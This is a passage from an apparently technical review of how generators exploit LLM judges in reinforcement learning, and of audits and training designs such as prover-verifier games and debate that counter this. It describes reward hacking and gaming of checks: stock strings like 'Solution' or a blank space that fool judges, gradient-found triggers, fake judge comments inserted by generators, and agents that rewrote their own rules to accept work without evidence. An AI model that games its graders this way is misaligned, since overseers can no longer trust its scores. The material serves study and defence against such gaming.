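Here μ_x is the typical score on prompt *x*, *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the *f*s are style features, such as the answer's length, its number of headings or whether it contains a particular phrase. The coefficients *b*₁ to *b*_K estimate how much each style feature adds to the score among equally correct answers.

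Suppose a judge gives answers that end with "Checked step by step" an average score of 0.70 and other answers 0.55. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second are correct, and being correct adds 0.5 to the score, then correctness accounts for 0.10 of the difference. The other 0.05 is the estimated bonus for the phrase. A simpler way to control for correctness is to compare only wrong answers, with and without the phrase.

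The estimate may still be misleading. A wrong answer with one slip deserves a higher score than a page of nonsense, so if careful answers contain the phrase more often, part of the "bonus" reflects their quality. It is also hard to separate the effects of features that usually occur together, such as length and headings.

Some flaws don't show up in an answer's wording or style. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small generators on GSM8K against frozen judges that had no reference answer. When the smallest generator was trained against a three-billion-parameter judge, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. A larger judge accepted an answer that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31, though every other step was right.

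In one pairing of generator and judge, Wang looked for stock strings among the answers that fooled the judge and found none. These answers averaged 186 tokens, against 183 for those that did not fool it, so length would not have distinguished them either. The symbols "####" appeared in at least 73% of the generator's answers in the first 50 steps but at most 2% in the next 50. A comparison of word counts would rank this change near the top, but the symbols' disappearance does not show that the judge penalised them.

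### Features inside the judge

Sparse autoencoders can suggest candidates that nobody has thought to measure. As a judge reads an answer, each layer of its network represents the text as a long list of numbers, *h*. A sparse autoencoder learns to describe *h* with a much longer list of features, *f*, of which only a few are active at once. *SteerRM* (2026) gives its training objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \mathrm{Dec}(f)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_1$$

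where Dec turns the features back into an estimate of *h*. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalises having many active features. People can often name what a single feature responds to, which is rarely possible for a single number in *h*.

*SAFER* (2025) runs a reward model on the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt and looks for features related to safety. An auditor could compare high-scored and low-scored answers in the same way to get a list of features instead of words. *SteerRM* uses pairs of responses that differ in format or style to find the features that respond to the difference. It then suppresses those features during scoring, without further training of the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score can be traced to a small number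 of features.

The features may reflect both substance and style. *SparseRM* (2025) lists ten features that are prominent in a language model's preferences on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. One responds to "WRONG, untrue remarks", which a judge of truthfulness should detect. Another responds to "Concluding or summarizing statements", and an auditor would want to know whether it tracks the truth or only the way an answer ends.

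The feature names are only interpretations, so they need testing like any other candidate. If the judge is still learning, an autoencoder fitted to it before co-training may have no feature for a pattern that the judge has since come to reward. The reconstruction may then get worse, but no new name will appear on the list.

### Probing the judge with fixed strings

Auditors can also test a judge directly by giving it worthless answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began doing this after one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference solution. The generator's answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently accepted.

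Zhao and colleagues turned this accident into a test with ten strings: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. They submitted each string as the complete answer to every question in five datasets, three of them mathematical. None of the strings answers a question, so any acceptance was a false positive.

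| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

A judge's average error rate across probes can hide a severe flaw. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, accepted a blank space as a correct answer on 66.8% of problems in the MATH collection, but accepted a comma on only 1.6%. A short list of probes could easily have left out the blank space.

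These models are now old, but newer ones can have similar weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues tested two judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems but rarely accepted any other string. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 1.5% of problems.

#### Why the exact set-up matters

The same model can wrongly accept far more answers under one prompt than under another. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the answer and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. On a collection of general questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge also often needs to see the question to assess answers of this kind.

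Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts gave mixed results. This cut the rate for Qwen2.5-72B on one collection from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. An audit is therefore informative only if it uses the prompt and sampling settings the judge will have in training, as Lyu and colleagues' audit did.

Larger models did not consistently do better either. Among Qwen2.5 models, the one with 0.5 billion parameters had the lowest false positive rate, but its verdicts barely agreed with human ones. The rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

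#### A judge retrained on empty openings

To fix the flaw, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer. These sentences typically state the task without solving any of it. They labelled the sentences wrong and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them together with 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judge's average false-positive rate was 0.1%, and its worst was 2.9%. Its verdicts matched human verdicts about as well as GPT-4o's did.

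The added sentences account for only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, already averaged 1.1%, down from 12.6% for the untrained model. But its worst rate was 11.5%, so the added sentences mattered most for the strings it handled badly.

The ten test strings were not among the added examples, but they are similar to them. Zhao and colleagues note that cues at the end of an answer, such as remarks about checking one's work, might also fool a judge, but leave these to future research. A judge with a perfect result on the ten strings could therefore still reward an answer for ending with "Checked step by step".

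A fixed list of strings is most useful for a judge in training if auditors run it on every checkpoint, because the strings never change and a rise in acceptance must therefore come from the judge. Automated search finds more strings than hand-made lists do. Zhao and colleagues showed this by searching for phrases with embeddings similar to those of their own phrases. They found, for example, that GPT-4o accepted "mental process" on 16.1% of GSM8K problems.

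### Searching with gradients

People who have a judge's weights can also ask which change of wording would raise its score most. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding *e*. If *S* is the judge's score, calculus gives an estimate of the effect of replacing that token with another whose embedding is *e′*:

$$S(e') \approx S(e) + (e'-e)^{\top}\,\nabla_e S$$

One calculation of the gradient ∇_e S estimates the effect of every word in the vocabulary. These estimates are rough because replacing a word is not a small change, so the most promising words still need to be scored by the judge.

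Eric Wallace and colleagues used this idea in 2019 to find "universal triggers", short strings that change a model's output on almost any input. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the method on a film-review classifier that correctly classified 91.0% of positive reviews. Adding a three-word trigger to the start of each review reduced this to 8.6%. A trigger chosen from random words by its effect on the classifier reduced it to 11.3%, and the hand-picked phrase "bad bad bad" reduced it to 37.8%. Most of the improvement over the hand-picked phrase therefore came from searching for a trigger, and using the gradient added little.

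The method tends to produce text that nobody would write, such as "zoning tapping fiennes", one of Wallace and colleagues' triggers. The search updates each word separately and doesn't require the words to make sense together. Arockiaraj and colleagues added a filter for parts of speech and a penalty for text to which another language model assigned low probability, and obtained phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage". That phrase is easier to read, but it also expresses a negative opinion of the film, so a classifier that changes its verdict on a review that opens with it may be responding to evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

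A nonsensical string can show that a judge has a weakness. But for a training audit, a trigger that works only moderately well but that the generator already sometimes writes matters more than a perfect one it would never write.

### Confirming that the pattern earns the score

Every search described so far produces candidate patterns, most of which will not be shared signals. To test one, auditors change only that pattern in an answer. If it is a phrase, they insert it into answers that lack it, delete it from answers that have it, and replace it with a paraphrase. The co-trained judge then scores both versions of each answer.

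Paraphrasing a rewarded phrase helps to show what the judge responds to. If "I went over each step again" earns the same bonus as "Checked step by step", the judge is rewarding a claim of diligence. If the bonus disappears, it depends on the exact wording. Auditors should also insert a neutral sentence of the same length, because some judges may favour any extra text. They should delete a neutral sentence from other answers too, because a cut can leave a gap that lowers the score whatever the sentence said.

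An independent verifier should rate both versions too. This is easy with an answer key, since a closing phrase doesn't change the final result. For essays, human experts would have to do the rating without knowing which version had been edited. The generator may have learned to check its work along with the phrase, so auditors should also compare the answers it writes with and without the habit.

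Nobody can cleanly cut out a pattern that runs through the whole answer, such as a confident tone. An alternative would be to suppress the corresponding features inside the judge, as *SteerRM* does for format and style. If the score then falls for answers with the pattern and stays the same for others, those features contribute to the bonus.

#### Allowing for the number of patterns tried

Suppose auditors insert a phrase into 200 wrong answers. The judge accepts 40 of them without the phrase and 70 with it, because 36 change from rejected to accepted and 6 change the other way. If the phrase had no effect, the two kinds of change would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 36 to 6 would occur about three times in a million.

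Now suppose another phrase changes 14 verdicts to accepted and 4 to rejected. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which would count as significant if this were the only phrase tested. But if the word counts supplied 500 candidates and none had any effect, about 15 would still show a split this uneven. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01% here. The first phrase easily meets that threshold, but this one does not.

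The correction has to cover every pattern that the auditors tried, including those they dropped after a quick look. They should also confirm patterns on different answers from the ones they used to find them, because a word that ranked first partly by luck will look impressive again if they test it on the same answers.

After confirming a bonus, auditors can test whether it is a convention by rescoring the same pairs with the judge's original weights and with judges from other runs. The generator may exploit the bonus even if it isn't a convention.

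### Ranking patterns by exposure

A list of confirmed flaws doesn't show which one to repair first. Lyu and colleagues rank a pattern by its exposure, the number of rewarded answers it can be expected to produce in one training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

*N* is the number of answers per step, *p̂* is the share of the generator's answers that consist of the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it.

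#### The experiment

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of useless string. Their generator, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote one on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so they planted the strings before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the generator on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with each kind of string. They rotated these percentages among three versions of the generator, so that the same string was rare in one and common in another. Together the strings made up about a quarter of the examples.

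They then measured both factors and recorded the exposures before training began. Each run had 300 steps of 256 answers, and a frozen judge was the only source of reward. A string counted as exploited once the share of test answers in which it fooled the judge was up by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

The generator exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first string it exploited had the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone identified that string in six of these runs, and the generator's starting habits alone identified it in two. The judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. One judge was more accurate than the model it was built on (97.9% against 93.3%), but the generator exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the less accurate model in only one.

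#### A worked example

In six additional runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two strings per run, in a combined 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one string was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one run with each of two judges.

| Judge | String | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 |
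| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unsupported claim that the answer is correct | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Imitation of a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

For the brace, 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69 gives about 4.3 rewarded answers per step. The generator began exploiting the brace at step 40, although an auditor who considered only the false-positive rate would have repaired "Thought process:" first. With the second judge, the generator exploited the unsupported claim. An auditor who considered only how often the generator wrote each string would have chosen the imitated system message. Ranking the strings by exposure correctly identified the one that the generator exploited in all six runs.

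#### Hard prompts

The advantage formula explains why, as mentioned earlier, the generator exploited the judges only on hard problems. If a judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer has the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The factor of 7/8 arises because Lyu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which makes the advantage slightly smaller than in the earlier formula. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, which gives advantages of about 1.8 and 0.7 respectively.

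For a useless string to spread, the judge must also accept it more often than the generator's ordinary answers. If the judge accepts the string 63% of the time and all answers 64% of the time, the generator gains nothing on average by writing it. In one run, an imitated system message had the highest exposure of any string still available, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, against 26% for ordinary answers, and it never spread. Lyu and colleagues therefore also tested a score that replaces the false-positive rate with the difference FPR − *q*, adjusted for the spread of the verdicts. This score separated exploited from unexploited strings slightly better than exposure did.

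The subtraction matters even more when the generator adds a phrase to real attempts. The judge would have accepted some of those wrong answers without the phrase, so auditors should multiply the phrase's frequency by the increase in acceptance they measured in the insertion test.

#### What exposure does not predict

Exposure predicts the first exploit but not later ones. Once one string fills most answers, *q* approaches that string's acceptance rate, so only a string that the judge accepts more often can still spread. In the table's brace run, "Thought process:" began to spread ten steps after the brace did and had replaced it by step 300.

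Blocking a single string may not help for long. Lyu and colleagues repeated two of their runs with a rule that rejected the string the generator had exploited. The generator exploited a different string instead, only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other.

The evidence also comes from one small generator, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and strings that the researchers planted. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the generator, so they are not 12 independent confirmations. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which may explain some of the difference in results between them.

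#### Mistakes that work on many prompts

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use a much simpler setting to show why a useless string can be more dangerous than an ordinary mistake. They trained a tiny network to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, a fixed verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In one condition, each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. In another, all 64 problems shared the same one. The verifier made the same number of errors in both conditions.

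At the end of training, 2.5% of the accepted answers were wrong in the first condition and 16.0% in the second, compared with 12.8% before training. True accuracy was 97.4% and 84.0%, respectively. The problems share one set of weights, so rejecting a wrong answer on one problem makes it less likely on the others, and accepting it makes it more likely. If a mistake is accepted on only one of 64 problems, the rejections on the other 63 counteract that acceptance. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own weights, the difference between the conditions almost disappeared.

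The choice of repair clearly mattered, since two repairs that removed equally many of the verifier's errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. The direction of the effect was less stable. With one wrong answer accepted everywhere, the final share of wrong answers ranged from 2% to 56% across ten seeds, and it also depended on the learning rate.

Li and colleagues conclude that audits should look for accepted mistakes that the model already makes on many problems, which fits with exposure. Lyu and colleagues' false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts one particular string, not the share of all wrong answers it accepts. A stock phrase can be used on any problem, unlike a wrong sum, which usually fits only one.

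### When the judge is also learning

If the judge is also learning, both factors in the exposure change, which is a second reason the ranking made before training can become outdated.

Suppose that, between step 0 and step 200, a phrase goes from 1% to 20% of the generator's answers, and its effect on the judge's acceptance of wrong answers from 10 to 40 percentage points. With 256 answers per step, the exposure rises from about 0.26 to 20.5, a factor of 80. Auditors who have saved both models can work out how much each contributed:

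| | Judge at step 0 | Judge at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator at step 0 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| Generator at step 200 | 5.1 | 20.5 |

The generator multiplied the exposure by 20 and the judge multiplied it by 4. With a frozen judge, the second factor would be 1. The factor of 4 is the part that could reflect a shared convention, but the judge may also have become more lenient towards phrases of this kind in general. Testing judges from other runs would show whether this happened.

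A judge trained on true labels should instead reduce its bonus for the phrase, as in the marker model. The exposure would then rise only while the phrase spreads faster than the bonus shrinks.

The patterns that deserve most attention in co-training may have zero exposure at the start, because a shared convention would begin with a phrase that the original judge ignores. The first search puts such phrases at the bottom of the list, so auditors need to repeat it at later checkpoints and keep testing the patterns that failed the first time. Besides exposure, they can rank patterns by how much the judge's bonus has grown since the last audit, which would reveal a new convention before it appears in most answers.

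## Training designs that keep the judge tied to the task

Training can be designed so that the judge loses reward when it overvalues any phrase. This lasts longer than blocking the phrases that an audit finds, which may help only briefly because the generator can soon switch to others. The main design of this kind is the prover–verifier game, in which a generator (the prover) argues for both true and false answers and a judge (the verifier) trains on true labels.

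### A prover that also argues for false answers

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. The verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends it a message and is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even when that answer is wrong.

In their smallest example, the verifier must decide whether a hidden bit is 1. The prover knows the bit and sends one of 16 tokens. It cannot send token 1 when the bit is 0, or token 0 when the bit is 1, so either token proves the bit's value. It can send the other 14 tokens in either case, so they prove nothing.

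Suppose the verifier starts by answering yes to token 7. The prover then sends token 7 for both bits. The verifier learns from the true labels that the bit is 1 only half the time when it sees this token, so it becomes less likely to answer yes. Token 1 only accompanies a 1, so the verifier learns to answer yes to it, and the prover does better by sending it whenever the bit is 1. The prover now sends token 7 only when the bit is 0, and the verifier learns to answer no to it. Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent leads to this outcome if every permitted token has some chance of being used at the start.

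A cooperative prover would not force this correction. If it is rewarded only when the verifier is right, the pair can use token 7 to mean 1 and token 9 to mean 0, much like the comma and full stop in rationalisation. Anil and colleagues trained such a pair for comparison, then froze both verifiers and trained provers to make them answer yes. The verifier from the game rejected every false claim, while the one from the cooperative pair rejected none, although it had also trained on true labels. (The paper's tables call these figures precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have zero precision. Specificity, which the text also uses, is the correct term.) The result was almost the same in a second task, where the prover told the verifier which part of an image to examine.

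The verifier's accuracy during training would not have shown this difference. Anil and colleagues warn that a verifier can be accurate because it detects a "tell", a pattern in the prover's behaviour that correlates with the label. They recommend freezing the verifier and attacking it, as they did here.

### How a stock phrase loses its bonus

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the game to written solutions to school mathematics problems. One language model plays both a helpful prover and a sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do. The verifier is trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to score the correct ones higher.

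Let *h* be the share of correct solutions that contain "Checked step by step" and *s* the share of incorrect ones that do. A solution with the phrase is then correct with probability *h*/(*h* + *s*). The numbers below are invented.

| Stage | Correct solutions with the phrase | Incorrect solutions with the phrase | Chance that a solution with the phrase is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental correlation | 40% | 10% | 80% |
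| Sneaky prover copies the phrase | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Sneaky prover overuses it | 40% | 60% | 40% |

In the first stage, the verifier learns to give the phrase a bonus. The sneaky prover's wrong solutions then score higher when they include the phrase, so training makes the sneaky prover use it more often. Once both provers use the phrase equally, it is no longer evidence of correctness, and training on the correctness labels shrinks the bonus towards zero. If the sneaky prover uses the phrase more than the helpful prover does, the verifier learns to penalise the phrase.

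In the marker model, true labels also removed the bonus, but only while the generator's answers still varied. Here each verifier also trains on solutions from earlier rounds, and some of those lack the phrase even if every current solution contains it. The sneaky prover adds wrong answers that contain the phrase, and the judge's training data in *Cooper* might not include such answers.

The protection fails if the sneaky prover does not copy the phrase. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that something similar happened under one of their reward formulas, where the two provers adopted distinct styles. The verifier could then tell them apart by style and learned less about correctness. The sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier in the third round than in the first.

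### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues ask for two properties, which they define as follows for a verifier that gives scores from 0 to 1:

- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it 1.
- Soundness: the verifier gives 0 to every incorrect solution that any prover from the same family of models could write.

Whether training is likely to produce these properties depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies. Anil and colleagues compare eight orders. If the verifier chooses its strategy after the question is revealed, it can adopt the right answer and ignore the prover. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because the verifier would use any information to reject false claims. If both choose at once, before the question is revealed, a complete and sound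 pair of strategies is an equilibrium, but so is a pair in which the verifier ignores every message.

Every equilibrium is complete and sound only if the verifier commits to its strategy first, before receiving the question. Game theorists call this a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the verifier chooses the strategy that does best against the prover's best response. If a complete and sound strategy exists, the verifier can reduce its loss to zero by choosing it, so it will not choose a strategy with a higher loss. If some wrong solution could still earn a positive score, the sneaky prover would submit it and the loss would be above zero. At equilibrium, therefore, no added phrase can get a wrong solution accepted.

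Anil and colleagues assume that each question has one fixed answer, that the prover's message depends only on the question, and that the verifier has a complete and sound strategy available. Kirchner and colleagues assume that the provers can represent every fixed mapping from problems to solutions. Their theorem also requires a reward that ranks every solution fitting the prover's role above every solution that does not fit it. Real language models sample their answers and cannot represent every mapping, and the reward that worked best in the experiments did not meet this ranking requirement. Gradient descent may also fail to find the equilibrium.

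Even the ideal equilibrium allows one kind of convention. Completeness covers only the solutions that the helpful prover writes, so a verifier could accept correct solutions only if they end with "Checked step by step". The helpful prover would always add the phrase, and both properties would hold. The verifier would still reject wrong solutions that included the phrase, but it would also reject correct solutions by anyone who did not know to add it. Training the verifier to accept correct solutions without the phrase, such as those from earlier rounds, would remove this requirement.

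#### Average and worst-case errors

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the 2021 theorem depends on its restrictions on the players' strategies. When these are relaxed, an equilibrium may lack the desired properties, and a valid proof system may not be an equilibrium. They restore the correspondence between equilibria and valid proof systems, up to small errors, by training for the worst case instead of the average. A phrase that fools the verifier on one problem in 10,000 barely affects its average loss, but it counts fully in the worst case. Nobody can measure the worst case over all possible problems, so Hammond and Adam-Day propose an adversary that searches for hard ones, though they did not use it in their own experiments.

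Their protocols also let the verifier question the prover over several rounds, or question two provers that cannot communicate. They tested these with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a program met its specification. Half the programs contained a planted bug. The two questioning protocols raised accuracy by about 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. The verifier with two provers also had the fewest programs that it misjudged in all ten attempts. These persistent errors are more relevant to a trigger than average accuracy, because a trigger would cause the same mistake every time.

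### The experiment of 2024 and its costs

Kirchner and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family over several rounds. In each round they trained the verifier and then the provers, starting each from its initial weights. Only the verifier's training data changed between rounds.

The verifiers were tested against new sneaky provers trained with three different rewards. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool. After the first round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Against verifiers with a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until the last of the five rounds. People given 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's work as training progressed.

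A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover may find it easier to predict the mistakes of a similar model, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, the game may offer less protection when one model plays both generator and judge.

They also tried ordinary co-training, without a sneaky prover. In each round, they trained a single prover only to raise the verifier's score, and stopped when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. They then added its solutions, labelled correct or incorrect, to the verifier's training data. The prover generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, so training the verifier on the prover's failures helped. But people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

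The game requires true labels and extra training for both models. It also lowers accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

The players can also share a weakness that the game never exposes. The labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through an invalid step counts as correct. The helpful prover is rewarded for writing such solutions, the verifier learns to accept them, and the sneaky prover doesn't expose the problem because it is rewarded only for wrong answers. If these solutions often use "clearly" to hide a missing step, the labels would not discourage the verifier from rewarding the word. The verifier also gets no training on kinds of mistakes that neither prover makes.

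### Solving first and explaining afterwards

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the loss of accuracy. They first train a solver only to be correct, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form that the verifier can check. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator argues for a wrong one. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

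The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and scored 56.9% on new problems, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. A prover trained in the ordinary game scored only 22.3%, but it could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain some of the difference.

Separating the tasks prevents the verifier's preferences from influencing which answer the system gives. The translator could still learn a stock phrase. When the solver is wrong, even a faithful translator has to justify a wrong answer. The experiment used small, old models and only two rounds, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the explanations easier to check.

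### Rewarding verdicts for their evidence

A judge can also learn to accept work without checking it during a long conversation, with no change in its weights. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) study and address this problem in *PROVE*, using a game by Xinrui Shi and colleagues. In each of ten episodes, two agents each solve a task and then judge each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete log. The logs run to thousands of characters, but an agent can send only about 1,000, so the only permitted verdict is to reject.

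After each episode, however, the agents learn whether their verdicts were right, and each verdict that matched the truth earns 10 points. If the other agent's work is correct with probability *p*, the expected rewards are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accept}] = 10p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{reject}] = 10(1-p)$$

Accepting therefore earns more points than following the rule whenever *p* is above 1/2. The agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average and following the rule earned 1.3.

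A penalty for accepting wrong work would help only if it were large. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting wrong work. Accepting without evidence still pays if

$$p - (1-p)(1+\lambda) > (1-p) - p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

The penalty must grow as the agents become more competent. It has to exceed about 11 at *p* = 0.87 and 36 at *p* = 0.95.

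#### The notes that precede the first acceptance

Each agent writes a private reflection after every episode and keeps it in memory. Of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule before they first accepted without evidence. One wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". After such a reflection, agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other reflections.

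Luo and colleagues call it collusion when both agents accept without the logs, but this is not a shared convention in the sense used here. All ten models in the original study did it, in 14% to 85% of episodes, so it is a common response to the feedback rather than one specific to a single pair. The agents also keep what they learn in notes that people can read, and limiting the agents' memory reduces the behaviour. A convention formed by weight updates, by contrast, might not appear in any written reasoning and would persist in a new conversation.

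#### A reward that depends on the log

Luo and colleagues left the game's feedback unchanged but trained the agents' weights with a different reward:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is now better for any value of *p*. A simple program compares the messages with the original log, so no judge's opinion affects whether the evidence counts as received. Each reflection gets the same reward as the verdict that follows it, which discourages reflections that lead to verdicts that break the rule.

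After training on 192 six-episode games, both agents accepted without the logs in 1.0% of episodes on new tasks, down from 65.0%. Their success rate at their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. They still received feedback that contradicted the rule, and 32% of their reflections after such feedback relaxed the rule, down from 78%. But they acted on a reflection that relaxed the rule in the next episode only 9% of the time, down from 72%.

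The improvement held even when the trained agent's partner was untrained. In that pairing, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, and the untrained agent did so in 69.0%.

Task success was lower when training covered only the judging part. It was 80.8% in a shorter run without a reward for the agents' own tasks, compared with 86.7% when they received one. The trained agents were also less strict in games where the messages were long enough to carry the log. They still accepted without a complete copy in 33% of verdicts, or 21% if the check compared only letters and digits.

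The method requires a rule about evidence that a program can check, such as running tests before approving code. A program can't do this for an essay, where someone has to judge whether the evidence is good. Even with a complete log, a stock phrase could sway the judge, and only the labels for correct work would discourage this.

### Adding a critic to a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a training design that uses no true labels. One model plays both generator and critic. The generator solves a mathematics problem, the critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker, frozen judge votes eight times. The generator's reward is *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. The critic therefore gains by persuading the judge that a phrase in the solution proves nothing.

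Without a critic, the generator learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions after 30% of training and in almost all of them after 60%. The judge's verdicts matched the answer key less and less, and accuracy fell. With a critic, the generator did not do this, and the judge's reliability stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with exact rewards. It then stayed close to that peak, which matters more for tasks without an answer key because developers would not have to guess when to stop training.

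The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and accusations, which often succeeded. Letting the generator reply compensated in part for the weaker judge.

Debate also takes longer to train, because only half of each batch trains the generator and the learning rate has to be lower. Frozen critics did no better than having no critic, so the critic must keep learning. Because the same weights produce the solution and the critique, the critic may overlook the same mistakes the generator makes. The judge was frozen, so the experiment shows that debate protects against the judge's existing flaws, but not that it protects against a convention. If the judge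 were also trained, the critic could still expose that the judge had started rewarding the generator's phrases, but the judge and critic could develop their own convention.

### Cheaper measures

The debate experiments also tested two simple changes without a critic, and both did worse than the ordinary setup. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster exploitation. Requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell rapidly after the peak. Making the judge commit to its own answer first worked much better in Zhou's experiments, but it only suits tasks the judge can solve.

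#### Freezing the judge

Freezing the judge from the start rules out a shared convention and takes no extra work, but the generator can still exploit the judge's existing flaws, and the judge cannot learn to assess new kinds of answers. Freezing it later in training would make permanent any bonus it had already learned to give.

#### Resetting the judge

Resetting the judge to its original weights removes a bonus it learned in training. But the judge may relearn the bonus if its next training data come from a generator that still uses the phrase more often in correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues reset both models in every round, so comparing their rounds does not show what effect the resets had.

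In the marker model, resetting only the judge can make the problem worse. Suppose the original judge gives the phrase a bonus of 0.5 and trains on true labels, and both models learn at the same speed. By the time the bonus disappears, it has raised the phrase's frequency from 1.8% to about 3%. Each reset restores the bonus and gives the generator another push of the same size. If every round lasts until the bonus is gone, the phrase appears in about 73% of answers after ten rounds. Resetting the generator too would prevent this accumulation, but it would also erase whatever else the generator had learned, unless developers keep its good answers as training data.

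#### Rotating judges from separate runs

Rotating judges would probably slow the formation of a convention, because the generator would be rewarded for it less often. Suppose four judges from separate runs take turns, and only one rewards a particular phrase. The generator then gets the bonus a quarter of the time. Averaging all four scores would also divide the bonus by four, but GRPO's standardisation undoes that reduction when the answers in a group would otherwise tie. If a single judge scores each whole group instead, only a quarter of the groups produce the full-sized update.

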